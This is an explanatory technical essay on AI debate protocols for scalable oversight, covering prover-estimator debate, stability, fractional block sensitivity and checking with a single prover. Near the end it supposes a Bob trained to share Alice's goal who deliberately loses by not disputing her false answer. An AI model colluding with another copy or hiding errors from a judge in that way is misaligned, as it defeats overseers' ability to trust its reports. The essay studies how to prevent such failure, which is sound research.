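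### One hidden flaw

The protocol is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, and factoring is again the simplest example. Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims for each that it contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false, but neither debater can find out which.

Bob knows from the fast primality test that the number is composite, so he gives Alice's opening claim a probability of 0%, and she gets no opening reward. For the intervals, he says that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be it, which gives every claim a probability of 90%. The random draw now always contains one false claim, so the result is always "not prime", which is consistent with his 0%. This works because he can say how the answers depend on one another. If he gave ten independent probabilities of 90%, all ten claims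 would come out true 35% of the time, and Alice could profit from the conflict with his 0%.

Alice then has to pick an interval, and she will probably pick one without a factor. The claim about that interval is true, so Bob's 90% is off by only 0.1, or 1/q. She splits it into ten smaller intervals. The chance that the next one she picks contains the factor is 1 in 100, so Bob says 99%, and he is probably off by 0.01, or 1/q². After six levels, he is probably off by one in a million. These odds, which made Bob almost certain to lose when he had to guess the false interval himself, now make his estimate almost right.

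Suppose a human checks the claim after the second split, and Alice bets that Bob's 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. The same is true if she bets that it is too high. She can expect to gain only if she knows something about where the factor is.

### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

Most false arguments are less symmetrical than this. Alice may vaguely suspect that some sub-claims are weaker than others, so Bob can't just assign equal doubt to each one. He needs probabilities that she can't exploit.

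Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as indistinguishability. Let h(x) be Bob's probabilities on question x. Let z be the true answers to the sub-claims and z′ a random draw from Bob's probabilities. A test f looks at the question, a list of answers and Bob's probabilities, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test f in a given class,

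|E[f(x, z, h(x))] − E[f(x, z′, h(x))]| < δ,

where E stands for the average over questions and random draws. The class contains the tests that a small circuit can perform with q calls to Alice's strategy. Dwork and colleagues had introduced almost the same notion in 2021 under the name outcome indistinguishability.

Weather forecasts can have a similar property. Suppose it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%, and the same holds for every other number she uses. Somebody who has only her forecasts can't make money by betting against them, but somebody who also has a barometer might. Similarly, Alice must not be able to make money by betting against Bob's probabilities, whatever she computes, but an observer who can factor large numbers might.

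To show that such probabilities exist, the proof starts by having Bob give all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability. If one of Alice's possible tests separates his probabilities from the truth by δ or more, the proof shifts them to narrow this gap. It repeats this step until no test separates them by that much.

This is online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess in small steps as new measurements of its error arrive. A known theorem guarantees that the average gap over t steps shrinks like 1/√t. Every step uses a test with a gap of at least δ, so the process must end after a number of steps proportional to 1/δ², with a factor that depends on q. Bob's finished strategy is a circuit that repeats the same corrections on any new question and calls Alice's strategy for each correction.

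Nobody can actually run this construction, because checking whether a test separates Bob's probabilities from the truth requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The theorem proves that a small circuit exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau suggested that this result might be too weak to matter in practice.

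Once Bob has such probabilities, Alice earns less than 2δ on average in every round. If the random draw in a round returned the true answers to the sub-claims, the agreed rule would give the true answer to the current claim. Alice's reward would then depend on predicting the error in the probability that Bob gave for this claim one round earlier. That probability already passed her tests, so she would earn less than δ on average. In the actual debate, the answers are drawn from Bob's probabilities, which changes her average by less than another δ.

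The only other reward she can get is the opening reward, which depends on how often she agrees with Bob's first estimate. By the same reasoning, she agrees with that estimate about as often as she agrees with the truth.

### What Bob has to compute

The soundness half of Theorem 6.1 adds these amounts up. For every strategy of Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most

P[Alice answers correctly]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

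where η can be as small as Bob likes if he is willing to compute more. He needs a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) that can call Alice's strategy at every gate. The bound holds even if her argument is unstable and nobody can feasibly answer her sub-claims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. This is true in the complexity-theory sense, because his circuit's size is polynomial in n when q and ρ stay fixed and the depth grows like log n. But the size includes a constant factor of 2^(3q), which comes from working with a probability for every combination of answers. This factor is 512 with three sub-claims per split and about a billion with ten.

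Bob also needs an η well below 1/ρ^(d+1), since otherwise the bound allows a lying Alice to earn as much as an honest one. With ρ = 2, ten sub-claims per split, nine levels and a question of 1,000 bits, an honest Alice can expect to earn 1/1,024. If η is one hundredth of that, the formula gives about 10²⁵ before any hidden constants, although the tree has only a billion claims at the bottom. For the same ρ and q, the formula gives less than the size of the tree only after about fifty levels.

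This is an upper limit from a proof that covers every possible Alice, and a real Bob might need far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether matching lower bounds exist for the size of his circuit. For now, the theorem establishes a principle, but its numbers are of little use for building a system.

Letting Bob run Alice's strategy also involves an assumption about what he knows. One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the factoring case, she could choose any interval she knows has no factors, say that Bob's 90% is too low, and collect a reward every time. Bob can defend himself by running her strategy before he commits to his numbers. If she always bets on claims she knows are true, he can learn from her choices which probabilities to raise.

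Irving replied that the theory is about debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one language model. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or her context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. If Alice is a stronger model or a very different one, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Why Alice has to commit first

In doubly-efficient debate, honest Bob has one strategy that works against every Alice. The theorem for prover-estimator debate guarantees only that for every Alice there is a suitable Bob, whose strategy may depend on hers.

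For example, suppose Alice can't factor 8,051, so Bob spreads his doubt evenly over the nine intervals up to 89. She then learns Fermat's method, which tries to write a number as the difference of two squares. Since 8,051 = 90² − 7², it equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Alice now knows that the false claim is the one about the interval 80–89. She can gain by saying either that Bob's probability for this claim is too high or that his probability for any other claim is too low. Bob can correct his probabilities by calling Alice's new strategy, but his old strategy doesn't do this.

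A Stackelberg equilibrium applies to games in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, sees it before responding. The follower plays a best response, and the leader chooses the strategy with the highest payoff given that response. In an α-approximate equilibrium, each player's payoff may fall short of the best they could get by up to α.

Alice can choose her strategy first because her honest strategy works against any strategy Bob might use. Bob has to choose second because the proof constructs his strategy from hers.

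Theorem 6.2 gives conditions under which Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium in which she leads. For ε = 1%, that probability is above 95%. Decompositions must be provable and stable for nearly all questions, and the exceptions may lower an honest Alice's average payoff by at most 2ε/ρ^(d+1). The theorem also sets η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and requires α < η.

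The proof compares Alice's payoff with what she would get by being honest. If she answers a fraction γ of the questions wrongly, Bob has a strategy that holds her average payoff to at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. If she switched to honesty, she would get at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob did. In equilibrium she can't gain more than α by switching, and Bob's response earns him within α of the most he could get. Together, these conditions give γ < 5ε.

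This applies only if the players are very close to equilibrium. With ρ = 2 and nine levels, α must be below about 0.00001, while the reward in the last round alone can be as much as a full point. Trained agents may never get that close. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that agents in prover-estimator games settled into degenerate strategies.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff when training hasn't succeeded. If the AI can't find stable arguments whose sub-claims it can answer, that average stays below a known threshold.

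### An average over questions

The soundness guarantee here is an average over a distribution of questions, whereas in doubly-efficient debate the honest side has a good chance of winning on each individual question. Bob's probabilities pass Alice's tests on average, so they may be badly wrong on a particular question, and Alice may receive a large reward for a false answer.

The payoff correlates with correctness, and honesty has the highest average payoff over many debates. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they don't prove that the judge can always tell which debater is right, and one debate is not a reliable check on an answer.

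The guarantee also doesn't restrict which questions Alice gets wrong. If she answers 95% correctly, the other 5% could be harmless mistakes or could include the one contract in ten thousand where a false answer does serious damage. Bob's strategy also depends on the distribution of questions, so the guarantee doesn't cover questions from a different distribution.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed that an average-case analysis was necessary, but left open how to make this precise. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has since proved a guarantee that holds for every individual question, using a different protocol for the same class of stable problems.

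### True arguments that lose

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety, because soundness holds even for unstable arguments. An honest Alice may still lose with a correct argument if it is unstable.

For example, suppose a correct proof has ten lemmas, each resting on ten steps, each of which rests on ten smaller steps, and all of them are necessary. The debaters have agreed on ρ = 2. A dishonest Bob says that the theorem is certainly false and that exactly one of the ten lemmas is wrong, so he gives each lemma a probability of 90%. He then gives each step 99% and each smaller step 99.9%, which is consistent with his earlier numbers. Alice gets no opening reward, and she gets 0.001 in the last round, when a human confirms the smaller step she picked. If Bob had been honest, she would have got 1/16, or about 0.06.

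Bob gives the same numbers for this true argument as he did for the false one in the factoring case, and the protocol gives Alice almost no reward for either. Agreeing on ρ = 10 instead would protect her, but her guarantee would then be only 1/10,000, and Bob's η would have to be even smaller.

Barnes made this objection in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work, but thought it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods, and called the paper's title "a bit misleading". As she understood it, the 2025 stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. She also said the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the original post on obfuscation.

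Pfau asked Barnes why she didn't think people should update. He argued that if obfuscation now threatens only completeness, that should be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a problem of completeness. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is doing this without also rejecting the honest arguments that look the same.

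Barnes seems right about the original problem, but besides ignoring suspicious arguments, the protocol stops Bob from defeating a robust argument with vague doubts. He has to put numbers on his doubts and is penalized if the numbers are wrong. There is also a case for distrusting fragile arguments when people judge the steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that we should be very suspicious of a conclusion that rests on many fuzzy human judgements and would change if any one of them changed.

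How much this matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without supervision and may know the right translation without having a compact, stable argument for it. Pfau suggested testing debate on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater can present another correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

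### The error in the first version

Brown-Cohen and Irving originally explained stability with an example in which Bob believes each sub-claim with probability 90% and should therefore believe the main claim with, say, 95%. This works if his doubts are independent. Suppose there are three sets of tests, of which two are enough to support the conclusion. Independent doubts of 10% about each set leave 2.8% doubt about the conclusion. But if Bob thinks the sets can fail only in pairs, the same 10% doubt about each set leaves 15% doubt about the conclusion.

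The 2025 definition did not cover this second Bob. It limited the error in his conditional probabilities, meaning his probability for each sub-claim given any answers to the earlier ones. In the arrangement with pairs, when the first set is unsound, the second is unsound half the time, so his conditional error reaches 50%. His marginal (overall) probability for each set is still off by only 10%. The corrected definition limits the marginal errors and allows them to occur together.

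Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen made the correction, and later wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with Brown-Cohen. The 2025 acknowledgements thank the proof checker Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof, but this error got through. The main numbers changed as follows:

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability limits | conditional errors | marginal errors |
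| Range of ρ | below 1 (1/2 in the theorem) | 1 or more |
| Reward ratio r | ε(1 − ρ)/4 | 1/ρ |
| Honest Alice expects at least | (1 − ε)/n | 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Size of Bob's circuit | O(q · 2^(2q) · n · d²/η²) | O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) |
| Correct answers in equilibrium | above 1 − 4ε | above 1 − 5ε |

Bob now states his whole distribution over the combinations of answers, which makes his circuit larger by a factor of 2^q. Alice works out the marginal probability of each sub-claim from this distribution. The change in ρ is more important, because errors shrank on the way up the tree under the old definition but now can at best stay the same, since all the sub-claims might be wrong at once.

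This also weakens the paper's original explanation of where stable arguments come from. The 2025 version showed how to make any argument in its class stable by backing every human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and taking majority votes at each level, following von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. If it isn't, the votes may produce a wrong answer, which puts safety at risk as well as usefulness.

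The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* works through such a case. Suppose all the evidence for a claim relies on the same flawed source, which misleads people 1% of the time. Each piece of evidence has an error rate of exactly 1%, so spot checks reveal nothing unusual. But whenever one piece is wrong, all the others are wrong too, so a vote among a thousand pieces fails as often as a single piece.

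Under the corrected definition, taking votes among pieces of evidence doesn't stop doubt from adding up over a long proof, even when the evidence is independent, because Bob's doubts about it can be correlated. Suppose an argument has ten necessary steps, each decided by a majority vote of three pieces of evidence. Bob can turn 1% doubt about every piece into 1.5% doubt about each step. If he also claims that no two steps fail together, this adds up to 15% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ = 15. More evidence raises ρ slightly, to about 16.7 with five pieces per step and toward 20 as the number of pieces grows. A more lenient rule, such as accepting a step if any one piece supports it, can lower ρ to 10 but no further.

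## Choosing sub-claims by how much the conclusion depends on them

The theorem about prover-estimator debate gives Bob probabilities that nobody knows how to compute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026 by Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, describes a protocol that handles the same stable arguments and gives Bob a simpler job. Alice answers every sub-claim herself. Bob then picks one at random, favouring those the conclusion depends on most. He doesn't have to know which of her answers are false.

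In their example, an AI agent called Alice carries out a social science research project and claims that a statistical assumption in her analysis is justified. Suppose there are 99 published papers on the subject, and everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of them are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Without reading any of the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking one she is wrong about.

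If Alice says only 50 papers support her, a single wrong answer can turn a minority into a majority, and Bob's chance of picking that answer may be as low as 1 in 50. The protocol lets him reject such a thin majority even if it contains no mistake.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Bob can do the same for other rules for combining answers if he can calculate how easily wrong answers could reverse the conclusion. Let f be the agreed rule that turns q answers into a conclusion, and let z be the list of answers Alice gives. A set B of sub-claims is a sensitive block if changing every answer in B, and no others, changes the conclusion. In the example, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of Alice's 66 papers.

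One measure of fragility, called block sensitivity, is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. Alice's 66 papers yield three blocks of 17, with 15 papers left over, so their block sensitivity is 3. Fractional block sensitivity lets the blocks overlap. It gives each sensitive block a weight w_B, and it is the largest total weight possible when the blocks containing any one sub-claim weigh at most 1 together:

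fbs_z(f) = max Σ_B w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

If every group of 17 papers among the 66 gets the same weight, the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit the definition to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. They note that when one rule feeds into another, the fractional measure of the combination is at most the product of the two rules' measures. This property is useful for debates with several levels, and plain block sensitivity lacks it.

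The definition is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a sum under constraints that are also sums. Every such program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. The dual puts weights t_i on the sub-claims instead of the blocks:

fbs_z(f) = min Σ_i t_i, where t_i ≥ 0 and Σ_{i∈B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The dual problem is to find the smallest total weight that gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets 1/17 and the other 33 get 0. The total is again 66/17, so neither solution can be improved.

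The weights can differ. Suppose the agreed rule also requires Alice's data to be genuine. The claim about the data is a sensitive block by itself, so it gets a weight of 1, and the total rises to 4.9. Bob then picks the claim about the data 20% of the time and each of the 66 papers about 1.2% of the time.

In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the fractional block sensitivity equals the stability bound ρ. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and let P(B) be the probability that exactly the answers in B are wrong. The conclusion is wrong whenever B is a sensitive block, so its probability of error is the sum of P(B) over all sensitive blocks. For any one sub-claim, the probabilities of the blocks containing it add up to at most ε. Dividing every P(B) by ε therefore gives weights that satisfy the first program, and the conclusion is wrong with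 probability at most ε times the fractional block sensitivity. Multiplying the optimal weights by ε gives probabilities that reach this limit, as long as their total stays below 1.

The number is also, up to a constant factor, how many answers someone has to look up to test an untrusted list, a problem Aaronson had studied earlier. His checker must always accept a correct list, and must reject with probability at least 1/2 if the true answers lead to a different conclusion. A checker has to look up 50 papers to be certain that Alice has a majority, but three random papers from her 66 are enough to expose a false majority more than half the time.

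### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining answers, the number of levels d and a cap ρ on the sensitivity. The rule may also reject a split if a person couldn't easily see that the sub-claims settle the claim. A debater who proposes such a split loses. Alice answers the original question, and each level then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. She loses if her answers don't lead to the conclusion she has already stated.
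2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. Alice loses if the optimal value is above ρ.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t_i / Σ_j t_j, and Alice has to defend her answer to it at the next level.

After d splits, a human answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer agrees.

If Alice claims that k of the 99 papers support her, at least k − 49 of those answers must be false for her to lose the majority, so the sensitivity is k/(k − 49). It falls from 50 when k = 50 to just under 2 when k = 99. With a cap of 4, she has to claim at least 66 papers.

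Under the printed rules, nobody checks Bob's calculation in the second step, so a dishonest Bob could defeat any argument by calling it too sensitive. However, he can be required to prove his objection with weights from the first program. Suppose Alice claims 50 papers and the cap is 4. Bob names five of her papers, each of which would reverse the majority by itself. Each paper is a block with a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is at least 5. The judge only has to recount the votes five times. Bob never needs more than q blocks to prove such an objection, by a standard fact about linear programs.

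A dishonest Bob can't do any harm in the third step, because an honest Alice has answered every sub-claim correctly.

### Why a random choice catches lies

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim. Let g be the correct answers to her sub-claims, and let B be the set of sub-claims on which her answers z differ from g. The rule gives her false conclusion when applied to z, since otherwise she has already lost, and the correct conclusion when applied to g. Changing her answers in B turns z into g and reverses the conclusion, so B is a sensitive block.

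Bob doesn't know B. But his weights give every sensitive block a total of at least 1, and all the weights together come to at most ρ. Therefore

P[Bob picks a sub-claim in B] = Σ_{i∈B} t_i / Σ_j t_j ≥ 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice has to defend a false answer at the next level, where the same argument applies. After d levels, the probability that she has already lost or must defend a false answer before the human is at least ρ^(−d). This is Theorem 4.2, and it holds for every false claim and every strategy Alice could use, however much computing power she has.

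Choosing sub-claims this way also deals with obfuscated arguments. If Alice wants to hide a single false answer, she needs an argument that one false answer can overturn, and Bob can reject it for that reason. If she uses a robust argument instead, she has to give so many false answers that a random choice has a fair chance of finding one.

One debate usually isn't enough to catch a lie. If a debate has three levels and every claim has 99 sub-claims, 66 of which Alice says are true, Bob exposes a lie with probability at least (17/66)³, or about 1 in 59. An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses any round. About 270 repetitions catch a lie with 99% probability. Each needs one human answer, while the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. If Bob instead picked from all 99 sub-claims with equal probability, it would take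 about 900 repetitions, because he would waste a third of his choices on sub-claims that Alice hadn't said were true.

The saving grows quickly with depth. With six levels, the same kind of argument needs about 15,800 repetitions, while the tree has 940 billion questions at the bottom. With majorities of 50 out of 99, Bob's chance at three levels is 1 in 125,000. Raising it to 99% would take about 576,000 repetitions, more than half the number of questions in the tree.

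Alice answers 297 sub-claims in each three-level debate, or about 80,000 over 270 repetitions. Theorem 4.1 guarantees that an honest Alice always wins if she can split every claim correctly, keep the sensitivity below the cap and answer any sub-claim directly. She must be able to answer sub-claims near the top without working through everything below them, because otherwise she would have to go through the whole tree.

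The theorem also assumes that the honest debater never makes a mistake. If errors make her lose 0.1% of debates, she has a 76% chance of getting through 270 debates without a loss. A judge could allow for this by counting losses over a longer series, since a liar loses at least 1.7% of the time.

### When every sub-claim is necessary

Suppose the conclusion is the AND of q sub-claims, meaning it holds only if all of them are true. If Alice says they all are, each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1. The sensitivity is therefore q, and Bob does no better than by picking a sub-claim at random.

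Halving a transcript is an example of this. The claim that a computation of T steps is correct splits into claims about its two halves, and both have to be true. So ρ = q = 2, the debate has log₂ T levels, and ρ^d = T. If exactly one of a million steps is false, Bob finds it with probability one in a million. Catching it with 99% probability takes about 4.6 million debates, so it would be less work to have people check every step.

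Most mathematical proofs have the same structure. For the earlier proof with three levels of ten necessary parts, ρ is 10 and ρ^d is 1,000, which equals the number of smallest steps, so choosing sub-claims at random does not reduce the work. A cap on ρ below 10 excludes the proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that future protocols could treat precise and fuzzy claims separately. Debaters would have to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and would debate only the rest. This division looks sensible because mathematical steps don't need human judgement, but people would still have to decide whether the formal statement means what the debate needs it to mean.

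An argument can also contain an occasional level at which every part is necessary, because the sensitivities of the levels multiply. Suppose a conclusion has ten necessary parts, and each rests on two levels of majority votes like the one about the 99 papers. Bob's chance of exposing a lie is at least 1/(10 × 3.9 × 3.9), or about 1 in 150. The cap would have to be 10 at the first level but could stay at 4 below it.

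### A limit for every protocol of this kind

Theorem 5.1 shows that a checking method that can learn about human judgement only by asking questions cannot work with far fewer than ρ^d answers. The proof favours the checking side by treating the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker who sees the complete tree of sub-claims and can question Alice freely. The checker asks the oracle at most m questions and can choose each one based on the earlier answers.

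The theorem assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, and that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers. For any checker that asks m questions, there is then a second oracle that reverses the truth of the original claim but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that errs with probability at most ε under both oracles must therefore ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. In the example with three levels of 66 out of 99, that is 58 questions for an error rate of 1%. The protocol uses about 270, so the number of questions could be reduced by at most a factor of about five.

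The proof finds a sensitive block that the checker rarely examines. The checker asks each question at the bottom of the tree with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most m. Let R be the sensitivity of the whole tree, treated as a single rule. Suppose we draw a sensitive block at random in proportion to the optimal weights w_B. Each question then falls into the block with probability at most 1/R. The probabilities of the questions in the block therefore add up to at most m/R on average, so for some block the sum is at most m/R. The second oracle reverses only the answers in that block. This reverses the conclusion, but a checker that asks none of those questions can't tell the two oracles apart.

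We still need to show that R is at least ρ^d. At the top of the tree, some sensitive block of sub-claims receives at most a fraction 1/ρ of the checker's questions. By the same reasoning, below each sub-claim in that block, some block receives at most 1/ρ of the questions asked there. After d levels, the fraction is at most ρ^(−d). This step requires the questions to be different, because if all the parts of an AND reduced to the same question, a single answer would settle them.

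The limit doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, because the theorem also counts Bob's own predictions of human answers as queries. Li and colleagues point out that the written-transcript protocol would need only one human answer on any of their trees, but would take time proportional to q^d, which is usually infeasible.

They call their protocol instance-optimal because the limit applies to each tree, not just the hardest ones. But Alice may be able to find a more robust argument for the same conclusion. The second oracle can also combine answers in ways that no group of people would. Real answers are related. For example, a lawyer who finds a phrase ambiguous in one clause will probably find it ambiguous in the next. A checker that used such patterns could learn about questions it hadn't asked, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of checker.

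Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. The methods behind IP = PSPACE relax it, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt them to human judgement. They also raise the possibility of exploiting the limits on Alice's computing power, since Bob can solve the same problems she can.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy

A strategy is dominant if no other strategy does better, whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Bob has to adapt his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters in their own protocol.

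If Alice has an argument that passes Bob's test, she wins every debate by answering truthfully, so no lie can improve her chances.

The claim needs a qualification for Bob, because his prescribed strategy guarantees a minimum chance of success against every Alice but isn't always the best reply to a particular one. If Alice always lies about paper 12 and Bob has noticed, he forces her to defend a false answer more often by picking paper 12 every time than by following the prescribed weights. Repetition makes the difference negligible, because after 270 debates the prescribed strategy exposes a lie with 99% probability, and no other strategy can improve on that by more than one percentage point.

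Li and colleagues argue that training is much more stable when each side has a good strategy that doesn't depend on the other's. This is plausible, although their paper is purely theoretical. The reward for honesty in a single debate is still small. With three levels of 66 out of 99, an honest Alice wins every time, but a liar could win up to 98% of her debates.

In a single debate, honesty also stops being Alice's best strategy when a true claim has only fragile support. Suppose 60 of the 99 papers support her and the cap is 4. If she reports 60, the sensitivity is 60/11, or about 5.5, so she loses. If she also vouches for six papers that don't support her, she passes the test, and Bob picks one of those six only 9% of the time. Over 270 debates with three levels, however, Bob would expose at least one of the six false answers about 80% of the time, and the judge would then reject a true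 claim.

### The three protocols compared

The comparison below uses the version of doubly-efficient debate with a full transcript and deterministic human judgement. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that one debate takes O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d³/η²) calls to Alice's strategy. The formula in the table comes from substituting η = ε/ρ^(d+1), the precision that their equilibrium theorem requires. They don't make this substitution themselves.

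| | Written argument | Prover-estimator | Choice by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments covered | complete transcript of T steps | stable decompositions | stable decompositions |
| Debaters' work | O(T log T) each | O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ · ρ^(2d+2)/ε²) calls to Alice's strategy per debate | Alice answers d · q sub-claims per debate; Bob solves d linear programs |
| Debates needed | 1 | on the order of ρ^d for a useful training signal | O(ρ^d log n) for near-certainty about one answer |
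| Human answers | at most 1 | 1 per debate | at most 1 per debate |
| Guarantee | every question | average over questions | every question |
| Equilibrium | dominant strategies | Stackelberg, with Alice first | dominant strategies, for Bob only approximately |

For example, suppose every claim rests on three sets of tests, any two of which are enough, so that ρ = 1.5 as before. With nine levels, the tree has 19,683 questions at the bottom. In the written-argument protocol, Alice has to answer all of them in advance. With sub-claims chosen by sensitivity, catching a lie with 99% probability takes 175 debates, in which Alice states 4,725 answers in total and humans answer at most 175 questions. For prover-estimator debate with a question of 1,000 bits and ε = 1%, the formula gives an upper bound of about 4 × 10¹⁶ calls, ignoring hidden constants.

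The new protocol therefore reduces the debaters' work but requires more human answers. Hundreds of answers are a lot for one training label, but a developer doesn't need near-certainty about every answer during training. The developer could run one debate per question and let the small advantage of honesty add up over many questions. Repeating the debate matters more when someone wants to rely on a particular answer.

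Both recursive protocols also go back to assuming that the same question always gets the same human answer. If 30% of readers disagree with a correct answer at the bottom of the tree, an honest Alice can lose there, and the theorem doesn't account for this.

### How Bob finds the weights

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes Bob's strategy as efficiently computable, but it gives no bound on his running time like the one Theorem 4.1 gives for Alice. His linear program has one constraint for every sensitive block, and there can be almost 2^q of these. With ten sub-claims, that is at most 1,023 constraints, which a computer can handle easily. With 99 papers, the groups of exactly 17 among Alice's 66 alone give about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ constraints.

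The majority vote is still easy, because all the papers that Alice counts in her favour play the same role and so must get the same weight. The same shortcut works for any rule that depends only on the number of "yes" answers. For other rules, Bob doesn't have to list every constraint if he can quickly find the lowest-weight set of answers that would reverse the conclusion, given some trial weights. If that set weighs less than 1, he adjusts the weights and tries again. Standard algorithms can solve the program this way in polynomial time. This works, for instance, when some papers' votes count double or triple.

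But some rules have no known fast method. If the rule is an arbitrary logical formula, deciding whether any change of answers would reverse the conclusion is the satisfiability problem, which is as hard as any problem in NP. This could bring obfuscation back in a new form. The agreed rule can depend on the sub-claims themselves, so it might give Alice some choice in how her answers combine, and she could pick a combination whose weak point Bob can't compute. To prevent this, the rule would have to allow only combinations whose sensitivity Bob can calculate, such as votes with small whole-number weights.

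Bob can use any weights that add up to at least 1 on every sensitive block, even if they aren't the best possible. His chance of picking a false answer is then at least 1 divided by the sum of all the weights. If he finds weights that add up to 5 instead of 3.9, his chance over three levels falls from 1 in 59 to 1 in 125. Overlooking a block is much worse. If he doesn't notice that the conclusion depends on the data being genuine and gives that claim no weight, Alice can lie about the data in every debate and he will never pick that claim.

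Apart from this calculation, Bob only follows a rule that everyone knows in advance. He doesn't read the papers, predict human answers or know anything about Alice's strategy. A judge with enough computing time could solve the linear program and make the random choice without him. A few months earlier, Chen and colleagues had removed the second debater for computations whose output stays correct when any small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Li and colleagues describe that condition as a special case of bounded sensitivity in which every answer gets the same weight.

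## Checking with a single prover

If a judge can choose the sub-claims without Bob, the result no longer depends on Bob's honesty. Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) set out to remove the second debater for this reason. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems, that both need the right incentives to argue against each other, and that one must be truthful.

Equal ability matters less than this objection suggests. When Alice writes out her whole argument, an honest Bob can beat her even if he is much weaker. Choosing sub-claims by sensitivity usually requires even less ability from him. The objection does apply to prover-estimator debate, whose theory assumes two debaters of similar ability.

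The honesty assumption is harder to defend. Suppose Alice miscounts the ambiguous clauses in a contract and Bob reports no error. The judge only asks people about steps that Bob disputes, so it asks nobody and accepts the false count. Rewarding Bob for winning gives him a reason to report the error, but training may not produce a Bob who does. If training left both copies of a model with a goal that the false answer served, Bob would deliberately lose by not disputing it.

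### Why one prover cannot check everything

Removing Bob limits what the judge can check. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) study computations that query a random oracle, whose answers come from coin tosses. They prove that no single prover can convince a judge of the result of every such computation if the judge does much less work than the computation itself. Chang and colleagues' result from the 1990s relied on a computation with exponentially many queries. The 2024 result covers computations short enough for a real prover to finish. It holds even if the prover and judge exchange many messages and the judge only has to resist cheaters with limited computing power.

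Chen and colleagues explain the obstacle intuitively by noting that if the output depends on every oracle answer being correct, the judge has to check every answer. Suppose a contract passes only if all 1,000 clauses are clear, and one clause, picked at random, is ambiguous. Alice behaves exactly as an honest prover would if that clause were clear. Everything she sends is consistent with a contract that should pass, so the judge can only catch her by asking a human about that clause. To catch her with probability 2/3, it has to ask about 667 clauses.

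Cryptography doesn't help, because Alice doesn't break any code. She gives an honest proof about a contract that differs from the real one in one answer, which takes no more work than telling the truth. If there is a second debater, Bob, he names the ambiguous clause and the judge asks one question.

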